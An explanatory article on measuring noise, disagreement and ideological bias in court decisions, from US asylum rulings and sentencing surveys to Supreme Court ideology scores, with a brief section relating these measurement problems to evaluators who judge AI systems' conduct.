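# Inconsistency and Ideological Bias in Judicial Decisions: The Evidence, and What It Implies for Judging AI Conduct

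## What does it mean for judges to be inconsistent or biased?

Judges are inconsistent if they tend to decide similar cases differently under the same law. They are biased if their decisions lean in one direction, for instance towards prosecutors or against a class of claimants. Researchers have studied both inconsistency and bias for more than a century, mostly in American courts.

*They fled danger at home*, a Reuters special report on the US immigration courts, follows two asylum claims, for example (Rosenberg, Levinson and McNeill, 2017). Sandra Gutierrez and a woman known publicly only as Ana sat on the board of the same parent-teacher association in Tegucigalpa, Honduras. In spring 2014, armed gang members threatened to kill each of them, and both fled to the United States with their children. An immigration judge in San Francisco granted Gutierrez asylum. A judge in Charlotte, North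 Carolina, refused Ana asylum and ordered her deported, though new lawyers later got her case reopened.

The claims were similar but not identical. An asylum seeker must show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a "particular social group", a phrase that courts have interpreted in conflicting ways. Gutierrez's lawyers relied on her political opinion and on two such groups, one of them her family. Ana's lawyer relied on political opinion alone. The Charlotte judge also doubted Ana's credibility, partly because she had earlier told an asylum officer that the gangs wanted money. The two courts are also under different appeals courts, so they must follow different precedents. After controlling for such factors, Rosenberg and colleagues still calculated that an immigrant was four times as likely to win asylum from the San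 Francisco judge as from the Charlotte one. The Justice Department disputed their analysis, citing data errors that it declined to specify.

### Courts and the room they leave to judges

Judges have discretion, meaning the law often permits a range of decisions and lets the judge choose among them. Precedent narrows the range, because a court must follow the earlier rulings of the courts above it. In a trial court, a single judge usually hears the evidence and rules, sometimes with a jury to decide the facts. The losing side can appeal, and in the federal system a panel of three judges normally reviews the ruling for legal mistakes and decides by majority. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court sit above the appeals courts and choose most of the cases they hear.

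Many courts assign cases to judges at random. This helps researchers because judges on the same court get similar cases on average, so a lasting gap between two judges' results points to a difference between the judges rather than their caseloads. Random assignment within a court does not ensure that different courts get similar cases, and Gutierrez and Ana came before different courts because they had settled in different states.

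In the traditional account of judicial discretion, which political scientists call the legal model, judges decide cases based on statutes, the constitution, precedent and the facts. Chief Justice John Marshall stated a pure form of it in 1824, when he called courts "the mere instruments of the law" that "can will nothing". The legal realists, a movement of American lawyers in the early twentieth century, rejected this view, arguing that legal rules seldom settle a contested case and that the judge's own outlook strongly influences the decision. Oliver Wendell Holmes had anticipated them in 1897 by describing law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". The attitudinal model, which grew out of legal realism, explains the votes of Supreme Court justices by their ideology.

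*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman 2014) relates philosophers' views on how often the law dictates an answer to the empirical work. Sceptics about rules think it rarely does. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the law dictates an answer in most cases but gives none in others. Ronald Dworkin held that every case has a right answer, whether or not the judge finds it. Fischman adds that nobody seriously claims judging is perfectly objective, so the useful empirical question is how far it falls short.

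Judges may not fall far short of consistency in ordinary cases. Cox (2023), writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review* about judges who are unsure which theory of judging is correct, grants that agreement on outcomes is widespread and that problems arise when the theories support different results. Disputes with an obvious answer also tend to settle before a judge rules on them, so the cases researchers can count are likely to be harder than legal disputes as a whole.

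### Bias, noise and the error equation

The terms for these failures come from statistics, and *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) brought them to a wide readership. Bias is an average error in one direction, which may be shared by all the judges or specific to one. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, whatever their average.

One of the book's examples is a 1977 survey of 47 judges by William Austin and Thomas Williams. According to Econlib's review, the judges' recommendations for a single burglary ranged from thirty days and a $100 fine to five years in prison. Differences in the lawyers or the facts cannot explain that range, because every judge considered the same case. However, the judges' answers did not send anyone to prison, and judges may be more careful when sentencing a real defendant.

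Where a right answer exists, bias and noise combine in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between the judgments and the right answer. Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 5 years and three judges give 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 6, so the bias is 1 year. Their differences from that average are −2, 0 and +2, and the squares of these average 8/3. This is the variance, or noise², so the noise is about 1.6 years. The errors, measured from the right sentence, are −1, +1 and +3, and their squares average 11/3. This mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, 1 + 8/3.

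This works for any set of numbers. Each judge's error is the difference between the judge's answer and the group average, plus the difference between that average and the right answer. Squaring that sum produces the two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero across the judges because differences from an average always sum to zero.

If all three judges agreed on 6 years, the mean squared error would drop from 11/3 to 1, even though all of them would be wrong. If they kept their scatter but lost their bias, giving 3, 5 and 7 years, it would drop only to 8/3. Kahneman and colleagues base much of their case for reducing noise on this arithmetic, because moving judges closer to their average reduces error even when nobody knows how far off that average is. Noise, unlike bias, can also be measured without knowing the right sentence, since the 8/3 was calculated without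 using the correct figure of 5 years.

### Three kinds of noise

The book distinguishes three kinds of noise. Level noise arises because some judges are harsher on average than others. Pattern noise arises because judges rank or weigh cases differently, even when they are equally harsh on average. Occasion noise is scatter in one judge's answers to the same case at different times, which mood or fatigue might cause.

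Imagine that Judge A would give a certain burglar 3 years and a certain fraudster 5. Judge B would give them 5 and 7. B adds two years to every sentence, so the difference between A and B is purely level noise. Judge C would give the burglar 5 years and the fraudster 3. A and C have the same average, but each defendant's sentence would differ by two years depending on which of them heard the case. This difference is pattern noise, and it can't be detected by comparing the judges' averages. If A would have given the burglar 4 years at the end of a bad week, the extra year is occasion noise.

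(The book itself files occasion noise under pattern noise and calls the remainder "stable" pattern noise. Listing the three side by side, as Econlib does, is simpler and loses nothing.)

*Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, reports that pattern noise, in the book's broader sense, makes up most of the total noise, and that its stable component is larger than its occasional one. If that holds for courts, each judge's average harshness, which is the easiest statistic to compile, misses most of the noise.

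The same decisions can show bias or noise, depending on whether one looks at a single judge or compares several. A review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books gives as an example of bias a judge who grants parole in 5 percent of cases while another grants it in 95 percent of the same cases. Each judge's lean is a bias when that judge is considered alone, but the difference between them is also level noise for a prisoner who does not yet know which judge will hear the case.

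Prejudice can count as either bias or noise. If every judge in a court is harsher to defendants of one race, the court has a bias. If only a few judges are, the *Michigan Law Review* notice points out, their harshness counts as stable pattern noise, because it is how particular judges respond to particular cases. Some noise is therefore neither random nor innocent, although the word suggests both.

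A single ruling cannot reveal noise either. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman insisted that noise is a statistical phenomenon, visible only across many judgments of the same kind. He recommends a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same cases to many of its interchangeable decision-makers and compares their answers. So the refusal of Ana's claim is not by itself evidence of noise, and neither is its contrast with Gutierrez, however striking it looks.

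### What if there is no right answer?

The main criticism of the framework builds on the book's own concession that "The error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments", which *Signal failure* (2021), an otherwise friendly review in Prospect, quotes. A predictive judgment, such as a weather forecast, can eventually be checked against the outcome, but an evaluative judgment, such as how many years a robbery deserves, may have no true value. Sentencing is among the book's leading examples of noise, yet it looks evaluative. The reviewer asks what would count as a good judgment when there is no true value to compare it with.

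The objection succeeds against the equation. The worked example assumed a "right sentence" of 5 years, but no court has a list of such numbers. Even where right answers exist, squaring also treats a sentence one year too long the same as one a year too short, and the book concedes that real errors in opposite directions are rarely equally harmful. Criminal law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, treats a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. Judges who consistently give harsh sentences could therefore do more harm than judges whose sentences vary and are sometimes lenient.

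That objection is much weaker against the complaint that sentences vary. The *Prospect* reviewer agrees that widely varying sentences are unfair whether or not a true sentence exists. Fischman gives two reasons for caring about inconsistency that do not depend on anyone knowing the right result. The first is that people can plan only if they can predict how courts will rule. For that purpose, as Justice Louis Brandeis observed in 1932, it may matter more that a rule is settled than that it is settled correctly. The second is comparative justice, the principle that equally culpable defendants should receive equal treatment. Some theorists deny that this is a separate reason, arguing that a gap between two sentences is only a sign that at least one of them departed from the law.

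The critics do establish that somebody has to decide which variation is unwanted. The *Michigan Law Review* notice criticizes the book for including "unwanted" in its definition of noise instead of arguing that the variation is unwanted. Why should a lenient judge count as noisy and an average one not? Sunstein's *Noisy Law* (2025) refers to "unjustified variability", and its possible examples include awards for pain and suffering and rulings on whether a risk is "unreasonable". This wording suits law better because it does not presuppose a true value, but someone still has to make the hard decision about which variability is justified. When two judges read an open-ended statute differently, each with respectable arguments, their decisions vary, and some lawyers would call that variation healthy.

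The difficulty is less severe in some areas of law than in others. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on tools that estimate the risk posed by defendants and prisoners. They choose that field because it has comparatively clear benchmarks: a defendant turns up for court or does not, and commits another offence or does not. They consider the legal correctness of an opinion and the right size of a damages award intrinsically hard to measure. A bail decision therefore contains a prediction that researchers can score, within limits, and the error equation applies to it to some extent. For most other rulings, researchers can measure how much decisions vary but not how far they are from correct.

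### Disagreement, error and ideology

A court can easily be divided, mistaken or political without being the other two, but public argument about judges tends to treat all three as the same thing.

Fischman measures disagreement as the probability that two randomly drawn judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. This is not the same as a gap between their average outcomes, as judges A and C showed. The error rate is the share of cases in which the decision conflicts with the result the law requires. To separate disagreement from error, Fischman imagines a court of two judges who decide every case wrongly and in the same way. If a third judge who is always right joins them and the three share the work equally, the error rate falls from 100 percent to 67 percent, while the chance that two randomly drawn judges disagree rises from zero to 67 percent. Anyone who tracked only consistency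 would conclude that the new appointment had made the court worse.

How much error a given amount of disagreement implies depends on one's view of law. Suppose that two judges would disagree in 40 of 100 yes-or-no cases. If Dworkin is right that each case has one correct answer, one judge is wrong in each of those 40, and their average error rate is at least 20 percent. It could be far higher, since both may be wrong in some of the other 60. If the law instead dictates no answer in the 40 disputed cases, the judges may have made no errors at all. Data on how often judges disagree can't show which view is correct.

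Ideology is a possible cause of a decision, not a measure of its quality. A judge may be politically inclined towards a result that the law requires anyway. Judges of the same party may disagree about how harshly to sentence burglars for reasons unrelated to party. If all the judges on a court shared an ideology, they might never disagree, and anyone who measured only disagreement would miss any influence of their politics. When judges on a court differ in their politics, ideology can produce level noise, if one camp is harsher overall, or pattern noise, if each camp is harsh towards different defendants.

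Whether ideology has much influence on judicial decisions is disputed. *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?* (Fischman and Law, 2009) opens with the objections of Judge Harry Edwards, of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., who denies that ideology broadly influences decisions and accuses researchers of portraying judges as knee-jerk ideologues. Some legal realists thought that legal rules were largely indeterminate but that decisions still followed predictable patterns. If they were right, a court's consistency does not prove that the law determines its decisions.

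### Judging the conduct of AI systems

The same distinctions apply to judge-like evaluators of AI conduct, meaning people, panels or models that examine what an AI system did and rule on whether it complied with a law, a policy or a written specification. Like judges, they apply a general text to particular facts after the event, usually with no answer key. Courts have done this for centuries and left records that researchers can analyse, so they are a natural place to look for the errors to expect from these evaluators. Giving the task to a machine does not automatically remove inconsistency. Kahneman and colleagues treat mechanical decision-making as free of noise, but the *Michigan Law Review* notice replies that this describes programs whose rules a person wrote in advance much better than systems that derive their rules from examples.

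## How can disagreement be measured when each case has only one judge?

Fischman defines disagreement by a hypothetical experiment in which two judges separately decide the same case, with the same lawyers, witnesses and evidence. Nobody can run this experiment in a real trial court, because only one judge decides each case. Statisticians call the inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. It arises in medicine too, because nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. To estimate a rate of disagreement, researchers must either create a second ruling or infer something about it from other cases.

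### Giving many judges the same file

The most direct way to get a second ruling on a case is to send the same written file to many judges, as Austin and Williams did with a burglary case. Researchers can also send the file to the same judges again months later to measure occasion noise, the variation in a judge's own rulings on the same case, which ordinary court records almost never show.

Questionnaires are less realistic than court cases because the judges hear no advocates and write no opinion. Fischman adds that some judges may refuse to take part if they suspect the results will support reforms they oppose. Auerbach and Sobel (2026) also warn in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* that model cases may include too few hard or easy ones. Fischman has more confidence in sentencing councils, where several judges independently recommend a sentence for a real offender before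 they discuss it. Few courts hold them, though, so most research relies on ordinary cases with one judge each.

### Comparing averages under random assignment

If a court assigns ordinary cases to its judges at random and each judge hears enough of them, the judges' caseloads are comparable. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes immigration judges' denial rates, makes this point.

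The main alternative to random assignment is regression, in which researchers record as many legally relevant facts as they can, remove the variation those facts explain and examine the rest. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, preferred random assignment because people disagree about which facts are legally relevant, nobody has a complete list of them, and most regression studies ignore the possibility that judges weigh the same facts differently. Random assignment avoids these problems because the relevant facts, whatever they are, balance out across judges on average.

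However, it measures only the difference between judges' averages, which is level noise. Hofer and colleagues call this the "tip of the iceberg" of the disparity that appears when different judges sentence identical cases. Some arithmetic shows how much of that disparity a comparison of averages can miss.

Suppose judge A grants 30% of comparable cases and judge B grants 50%. Let x be the percentage of cases that both would grant. A alone would grant 30 − x percent and B alone would grant 50 − x percent, so they disagree in

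(30 − x) + (50 − x) = 80 − 2x percent of cases.

Nobody observes x, the percentage of cases that both judges would grant, but it must lie between 0 and 30, because A grants only 30% of cases. Since B grants 50%, the judges would disagree in at least 20% of cases (if x is 30) and at most 80% (if x is 0). If their decisions are independent, meaning that A's ruling on a case gives no clue to B's, they would both grant the same 15% of cases (30% of 50%) and disagree in 50%.

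| | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Neither grants | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B grants every case that A grants | 30% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Decisions are independent | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| No case would win before both | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 80% |

All three rows fit the same published grant rates. In general, if two judges grant shares p and q of the cases, the share on which they disagree is at least |p − q|. It is at most p + q if that sum is 1 or less, and at most 2 − p − q if the sum is more than 1, because the two sets of grants must then overlap. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

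The bounds on how often two judges would disagree are widest when each grants half their cases. Their grant rates are then equal, but they could disagree in anywhere from none to all of the cases. For example, if half the claims are political and half are religious, judge A might grant 90% of the political claims and 10% of the religious ones, while judge B does the reverse. Both grant 50% overall, yet they disagree in at least 80% of cases.

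If two judges would each grant 5% of the same claims, they can disagree on at most 10% of them, even if they never grant the same claim. High agreement on a court that refuses almost everybody is therefore partly a result of its low grant rate.

Data on what happens after a ruling can sometimes reveal disagreement between judges who are equally lenient on average. *Leniency Designs* (2025) is a manual for economists who use random assignment to study the effects of decisions such as jailing a defendant before trial. It points out that if two equally lenient judges always rank cases alike, they must make the same decisions, so the people assigned to them should have the same outcomes on average. Suppose each judge jails 40% of defendants, but one judge's defendants are later rearrested more often. The judges may well be jailing different people, but the assignment might also not have been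 random, or the judges might have affected the defendants in some other way. The test cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot prove that the judges agree, even if the rearrest rates are equal.

Grouping judges hides disagreement in the same way. Suppose that two judges appointed by Democrats grant 20% and 60% of cases, and two appointed by Republicans grant 10% and 50%. The party averages are 40% and 30%, a gap of 10 points. But the average gap between two judges is 30 points, so two judges drawn at random would disagree, on average, in at least 30% of cases. Comparing only the party averages would miss most of this disagreement, because most of the variation is between judges appointed by the same party.

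### Checking the bounds where judges sit together

When several judges hear the same case, researchers can count their disagreements directly. Fischman does this for two Supreme Court justices over the 2000–2009 terms, to see where their disagreement falls within the range that their voting rates allow. As a standard database codes the votes, Justice Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction in 29% of cases and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in 62%. These rates alone would be consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. The two justices actually disagreed in 41%. Ginsburg voted in the liberal direction and Thomas did not in 37% of cases, and the reverse happened in 4%.

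The true figure is near the floor here because the two justices mostly ranked cases alike, though Ginsburg applied a different threshold. The floor is exact only if the more generous judge grants every case that the stricter one would. Economists who study judges often make that assumption, and Sigstad tested it in *Monotonicity among Judges* using the votes of judges who sat together. According to BI Norwegian Business School (2026), the data cover more than 2,900 cases in five settings, including the US Supreme Court, the Norwegian Court of Appeals and an appeal court in São Paulo. The school presents the findings as a "green light" for using random assignment to evaluate legal and social policy. The findings are reassuring about estimates of how decisions affect people, but a strict judge and a lenient one can still disagree often even if they rank cases identically.

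Results from panels also may not apply to judges who sit alone. Judges on a panel discuss the case, and many prefer to avoid a public dissent, so their votes are not independent. Appealed cases are not typical of the cases trial judges hear. Fischman mentions a further difficulty that applies to single-judge courts too. If the parties settle every clear case, the remaining cases may all be close. Judges who would rank the full range of disputes in the same order might then have no common ranking of the cases they decide, and their disagreement could approach the ceiling.

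### Narrowing the range

Fischman extends the bounds from two judges to a whole court by asking how often two randomly drawn judges would disagree. His example has seven judges, who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. The minimum disagreement rate is the average difference in grant rates across all 21 pairs, which is 21%. The maximum is 50.5%, which is lower than the average of the 21 pairs' maximums because the pairs can't all reach their maximums at once. When three judges answer a yes-or-no question, at least two of them must agree.

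The same seven rates also limit how often the judges can be right. If every case has one correct answer, the average error rate is lowest when the middle judge, who grants 30%, is always correct. The other judges' rates differ from 30% by 20, 10, 5, 5, 20 and 30 points, and dividing the total of 90 by seven gives an average error rate of at least 12.9%. If no judge errs, the law must leave at least 50% of the cases open to either outcome, because the strictest and most generous judges' rates differ by 50 points. Fischman draws a curve between these extremes, along which the minimum error rate falls as the assumed share of open cases rises.

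A range of 21% to 50.5% is too wide for most purposes. A reform could greatly reduce disagreement and still leave the ranges before and after it overlapping. One remedy is to calculate the bounds separately for each type of case and then average them, which never widens the range and often narrows it. Suppose half the cases before judges A and B are stronger and half are weaker. A grants 50% of the stronger cases and 10% of the weaker ones, and B grants 70% and 30%. Their overall rates are still 30% and 50%. But they can disagree in at most 80% of the stronger cases and 40% of the weaker ones, so the ceiling falls from 80% to 60%, while the floor stays at 20%.

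Auerbach and Sobel compare each judge with a randomly chosen colleague who could have received the same case, and estimate from the recorded facts how likely each would be to grant it. They calculate the ordinary gap between the two, and also the size of the gap regardless of its direction. With the second measure, a judge who is harsh on one type of case and generous on another does not look average because the differences cancel out.

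Narrowing the range for agreement requires assumptions about facts that the records omit, such as how convincing a witness was. The assumptions are that both judges would see these facts, that each would decide without regard to the other, and that evidence making one judge more likely to grant a claim would never make the other less likely to. Under these assumptions, the judges disagree no more often than they would if their decisions were independent within each type of case. If A and B decided independently in this sense, they would disagree in 50% of the stronger cases and 34% of the weaker ones, or 42% overall, so the range for their disagreement is now 20% to 42%.

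To get a single figure, Auerbach and Sobel add a number, alpha, for how much the unrecorded facts reduce disagreement between the judges compared with the recorded ones. In the example, sorting cases by recorded type reduced the disagreement expected under independence from 50% to 42%. If the unrecorded facts matter equally (alpha = 1), they reduce it by another 8 points, to 34%. Larger values of alpha lower the estimate towards the floor.

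Auerbach and Sobel consider an alpha of 1 more than reasonable for asylum cases, because the records they used contain nothing about the merits of individual claims. Using that value, they estimate much more agreement among immigration judges than earlier writers had inferred from gaps in grant rates. Their argument is plausible, but nobody can check alpha with data from cases that had one judge each. The assumption that evidence pushes all judges in the same direction could also be wrong. A polished, detailed story might persuade one judge and make another suspect coaching. If such reactions are common, the assumption makes the method miss some of the pattern noise it is supposed to detect.

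Auerbach and Sobel report agreement as a plain percentage. Many researchers instead use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance and divides the remainder by the largest value it could take. Auerbach and Sobel object that kappa calculates chance agreement as if the two judges' decisions were unrelated, which is never true of judges who respond to the same features of a case.

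### When assignment is not a lottery

All these comparisons of rates depend on judges receiving similar cases, which random assignment may not ensure. The mix of cases changes over time, and judges whose periods of service do not overlap could not have received any of the same cases. Some judges also have specialised dockets. In immigration courts, for example, one judge may hear all the claims of unaccompanied children. Auerbach and Sobel address both problems by choosing the comparison judge from those holding hearings in the same court on the same day.

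Reassignment is harder to handle, because in 28.7% of Auerbach and Sobel's cases one judge presided at the start and another at the end. Earlier studies credited the outcome to the judge who finished the case, but that judge was not chosen at random. Auerbach and Sobel credit it to the judge who first received the case, just as medical researchers analyse patients according to the treatment they were assigned, whether or not they took it. This keeps the comparison fair, but it can make judges look more alike than they are, because some outcomes credited to one judge were decided by another.

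People also react once they know who their judge is. Some immigrants would apply for asylum only after the government has begun proceedings to remove them and a judge has the case, and they may decide not to if the judge is known to be strict. Auerbach and Sobel therefore include only claims that began before any judge was involved. They also don't control for whether the applicant had a lawyer, because in more than 10% of cases this was determined after the first hearing and so might depend on the judge.

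Fischman found that asylum seekers in New York were more likely to abandon or withdraw their claims when their judge seldom granted asylum. A study that drops these cases compares a strict judge's most determined applicants with nearly all of a lenient judge's, and may understate the difference between the two judges. Fischman, like Auerbach and Sobel, counts these cases as not granted. But then two judges count as agreeing on any case that would have lapsed before both of them, even though neither would have ruled on its merits. About 60% of the cases in Auerbach and Sobel's data ended with neither a grant nor a denial.

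Researchers can test whether cases were assigned to judges at random by checking whether features fixed before assignment, such as nationality, are spread evenly across judges. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *How Eviction Court Governs*, ran such checks on Philadelphia's eviction docket. Within broad groups of cases, the judges' caseloads differed too much, and narrowing the groups to make the caseloads similar left too few cases. The judges' results did differ, but Papamichalis and Ruane treat this as a fact about how the courtrooms work, not as the effect of being assigned one judge instead of another.

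### Judges with few cases

Even perfectly random assignment of cases leaves sampling error. A judge who would grant 30% of all cases in the long run may happen to receive 50 unusually strong ones. With 50 cases, the standard error of the grant rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points, and with 500 cases it is about 2 points. If twenty judges all had a true rate of 30% and heard 50 cases each, the highest and lowest observed rates would typically be about 24 points apart, which could be mistaken for real disagreement.

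The same luck inflates Fischman's floor. When all judges have identical true rates, the floor should be zero, but their observed rates almost always differ, so the estimate is positive. He corrects for this by repeatedly resampling his data and measuring how much the estimate rises. The correction may still be too small when judges have few cases and nearly equal rates.

A random-effects model addresses the problem by treating the judges' true rates as draws from a common distribution. The researcher first estimates how widely the true rates vary, by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the part that sampling error would produce. Each judge's rate is then moved towards the court's average, a step known as shrinkage:

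estimate = court average + w × (judge's rate − court average)

w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

Suppose the court average is 30% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. For a judge with 50 cases, w, the weight on the judge's own rate, is 100 / (100 + 42), or about 0.70, so an observed rate of 50% shrinks to 44%. For a judge with 500 cases, w is about 0.96, and the same observed rate shrinks only to 49%. Shrinkage therefore makes a real outlier with few cases look closer to the average than he or she is.

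The simplest version of the model gives each judge one number, which raises or lowers the chance that the judge grants each case. It therefore captures level noise but leaves pattern noise unexplained. Richer models let judges respond differently to different facts. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) trained separate models on the past rulings of individual French appeal judges in child custody disputes, and one general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on a measure of predictive accuracy, while the general model scored 82.63% despite having at least 20 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not transfer to other judges.

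Zambrano takes this as evidence that the identity of the judge affects the outcome. It may, but the courts in the data also differed in how often they placed children with their mothers (59% in Bourges and 74% in Montpellier). A model trained on one judge's rulings may therefore reflect the kinds of families who come before that court as well as the judge's own habits. Separating the two would require cases assigned to judges at random.

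## Does ideology predict the votes of US Supreme Court justices?

Political scientists have studied the votes of US Supreme Court justices since the 1940s, and they broadly agree that a justice's ideology predicts how often he or she will vote for the liberal or the conservative side. All nine justices normally vote on each case, so a gap between two justices' voting records can't come from a difference in their caseloads. Political scientists disagree about whether justices are simply voting for the policies they like, and about how much the law influences their votes.

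### The attitudinal model

C. Herman Pritchett, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, began this line of research. For *The Roosevelt Court* (1948), he counted how often each pair of justices agreed in cases that divided the Court. The same justices kept voting together, and he could arrange them roughly from left to right. He took this as a sign that their own attitudes affected their decisions.

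Harold Spaeth, later joined by Jeffrey Segal, developed the idea into the attitudinal model, which they set out in *The Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model* (1993) and revised in a 2002 successor. In their account, justices decide a case by weighing its facts against their own ideological positions. Police searches, which they studied in detail, are an example. Searching a home without a warrant is more intrusive than searching a car with good reason, so a moderate justice might accept only the search of the car. A very liberal justice might reject both searches, and a very conservative one might accept both.

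Lee Epstein, introducing a 2003 symposium on the model in the newsletter *Law and Courts*, listed the conditions that free justices to vote this way. They don't answer to voters or politicians, they have no ambition for higher office, and they sit on a court of last resort that chooses its own cases. No other American judges meet all these conditions, so Epstein limited the model to the Supreme Court. The model is mainly a theory of votes on the merits (which side should win), not of the justices' other work, such as choosing cases or bargaining over the wording of opinions.

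### Measuring ideology before the votes

Pritchett's method is circular. If the only evidence that Justice Thurgood Marshall was a liberal is that he voted liberally, his liberalism cannot explain his votes. Researchers needed a measure of ideology that did not depend on the votes. *All Relationships Dissipate Except This* (Segal 2017) describes several early attempts. Stuart Nagel used judges' party membership and later sent them a questionnaire about their views. David Danelski coded speeches that two justices had given before joining the Court, but many nominees have given too few speeches for this to work.

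Segal and Albert Cover (1989) turned to newspaper editorials published between a justice's nomination and confirmation. They used two left-leaning papers, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and two that then leaned right, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*. Coders classified each relevant paragraph according to whether it portrayed the nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative. The score is

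(liberal paragraphs − conservative paragraphs) / (liberal + moderate + conservative paragraphs)

The score runs from −1, if every editorial paragraph portrays the nominee as conservative, to +1, if every paragraph portrays the nominee as liberal. A nominee with six liberal paragraphs, two moderate and two conservative would score (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Votes on the Supreme Court cannot affect the score, because the editorials came first. But the score is not entirely independent of judging, because many nominees were already judges and editorial writers could read their rulings.

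Segal and Cover then compared the scores with the share of liberal votes that each justice cast in civil liberties cases. The correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the justices fell exactly on a straight line and 0 that the scores gave no linear guide to their votes. Segal's 2017 article brings together the later results:

| Justices | Votes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 18, from Earl Warren to Anthony Kennedy | Civil liberties, 1953–1988 | 0.80 |
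| 31, from Hugo Black to Clarence Thomas | Civil liberties, 1946–1992 | 0.69 |
| Justices of the 1953–1999 terms | Civil liberties | 0.76 |
| Eight members of the Roberts Court before the 2016 term | All cases | 0.94 |

The figure of 0.69 is lower because it includes justices appointed by Presidents Roosevelt and Truman. Segal, Epstein and colleagues (1995), in *Ideological Values and the Votes of U.S. Supreme Court Justices Revisited*, found a strong link between ideology and votes for appointees from Eisenhower to the first President Bush, but a less robust one for these earlier justices. One reason may be that the mix of cases before the Court changed during their careers. Cameron and Park (2009), in *How Will They Vote?*, give the example of Stanley Reed, a Roosevelt appointee who supported a strong federal government. This made him look liberal when the Court mostly heard cases on economic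 regulation, and conservative once it turned to national security.

The rise to 0.94 suggests that ideology now predicts votes better, but it is based on only eight justices. If they are treated as a sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.70 to 0.99, which includes the original 0.80. Cameron and Park provide separate evidence of a change. They combined the editorials with other information available at nomination, such as the nominee's record in Congress or the president's politics. For justices confirmed after about 1957, this measure explained 77% of the variation in their average voting scores over their first five years. It was much less successful for earlier justices.

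Cameron and Park suggest that presidents may have learned to choose more predictable nominees, as does Segal. Segal also points out that newspapers now publish more editorials about each nominee and that interest groups give editorial writers more information. Both changes would make the scores more accurate even if the justices behaved as before, so a stronger correlation does not prove that the Court has become more ideological.

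A correlation of 0.94 concerns each justice's average voting record, so it doesn't mean that anyone could predict 94% of individual votes. On Segal's chart of the Roberts Court, those averages range from roughly 30% to 70% conservative. If a justice votes liberally 65% of the time, someone who guessed "liberal" in every case would be wrong in 35% of them.

Howard Gillman, a critic in the 2003 symposium, objected that Segal and Spaeth had tested the scores mainly on civil liberties cases, where ideology is likely to matter most. Segal and Spaeth reran the test on nearly all the Court's cases from 1953 to 1999, and the correlation changed only from 0.758 to 0.757. This answers the objection that they had chosen convenient data. But an overall correlation can hide subjects in which ideology matters little. Cameron and Park found that neither the editorials nor their own measure predicted votes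 in tax cases well.

Gillman also objected that somebody has to decide which votes are liberal. In *Bush v. Gore*, the 2000 case that ended Florida's recount and made George W. Bush president, the majority relied on the constitutional right to equal protection, which liberals usually favour. Spaeth's database nevertheless codes the decision as conservative. Spaeth acknowledged that he had no fixed rule for such choices. He and Segal replied that checks of the coding had found very few errors, with agreement above 98%. High agreement shows that coders apply the same conventions, but those conventions could still be wrong.

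How well ideology predicts votes can depend heavily on which issue a case is taken to be about. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court upheld federal power to ban home-grown medical marijuana. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Revisiting the Supreme Court and the Attitudinal Model*, ideology correctly predicts seven of the nine votes if the case is about federal power, but arguably gets seven wrong if it is about marijuana.

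### Martin-Quinn scores

In *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo for the U.S. Supreme Court, 1953–1999* (2002), Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn devised scores that avoid this coding problem by relying only on which justices voted together. The scores can also change over a justice's time on the Court, whereas an editorial score is fixed before confirmation.

The method starts with the cases that divided the Court and records whether each justice voted to reverse the lower court or to affirm it. Unanimous cases drop out because they do not help to tell the justices apart. Each justice then gets an unknown position θ on a line, and each case gets two unknown numbers, a and b. The model assumes that

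probability of a vote to reverse = Φ(a + b × θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The number a makes a vote to reverse more or less likely for everyone, and b measures how strongly, and in which direction, the case divides the justices along the line. If a is 0 and b is 1, a justice at −1 has a 16% chance of voting to reverse and a justice at +2 has a 98% chance. If b is −1, the pattern flips and the justice at −1 becomes the likelier of the two to reverse. If b is 0, position on the line has no bearing on the vote.

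Martin and Quinn allow for change by assuming that a justice's position each term equals the previous term's position plus a small random shift. They also specify approximate starting positions for a few well-known justices, such as William O. Douglas on the left and William Rehnquist on the right. This fixes the scale, with higher scores being more conservative. A computer then repeatedly draws sets of justices' positions and the numbers describing each case that fit the recorded votes and these assumptions. The published score is the average of a justice's positions across the draws, and the spread of those positions indicates how uncertain the score is.

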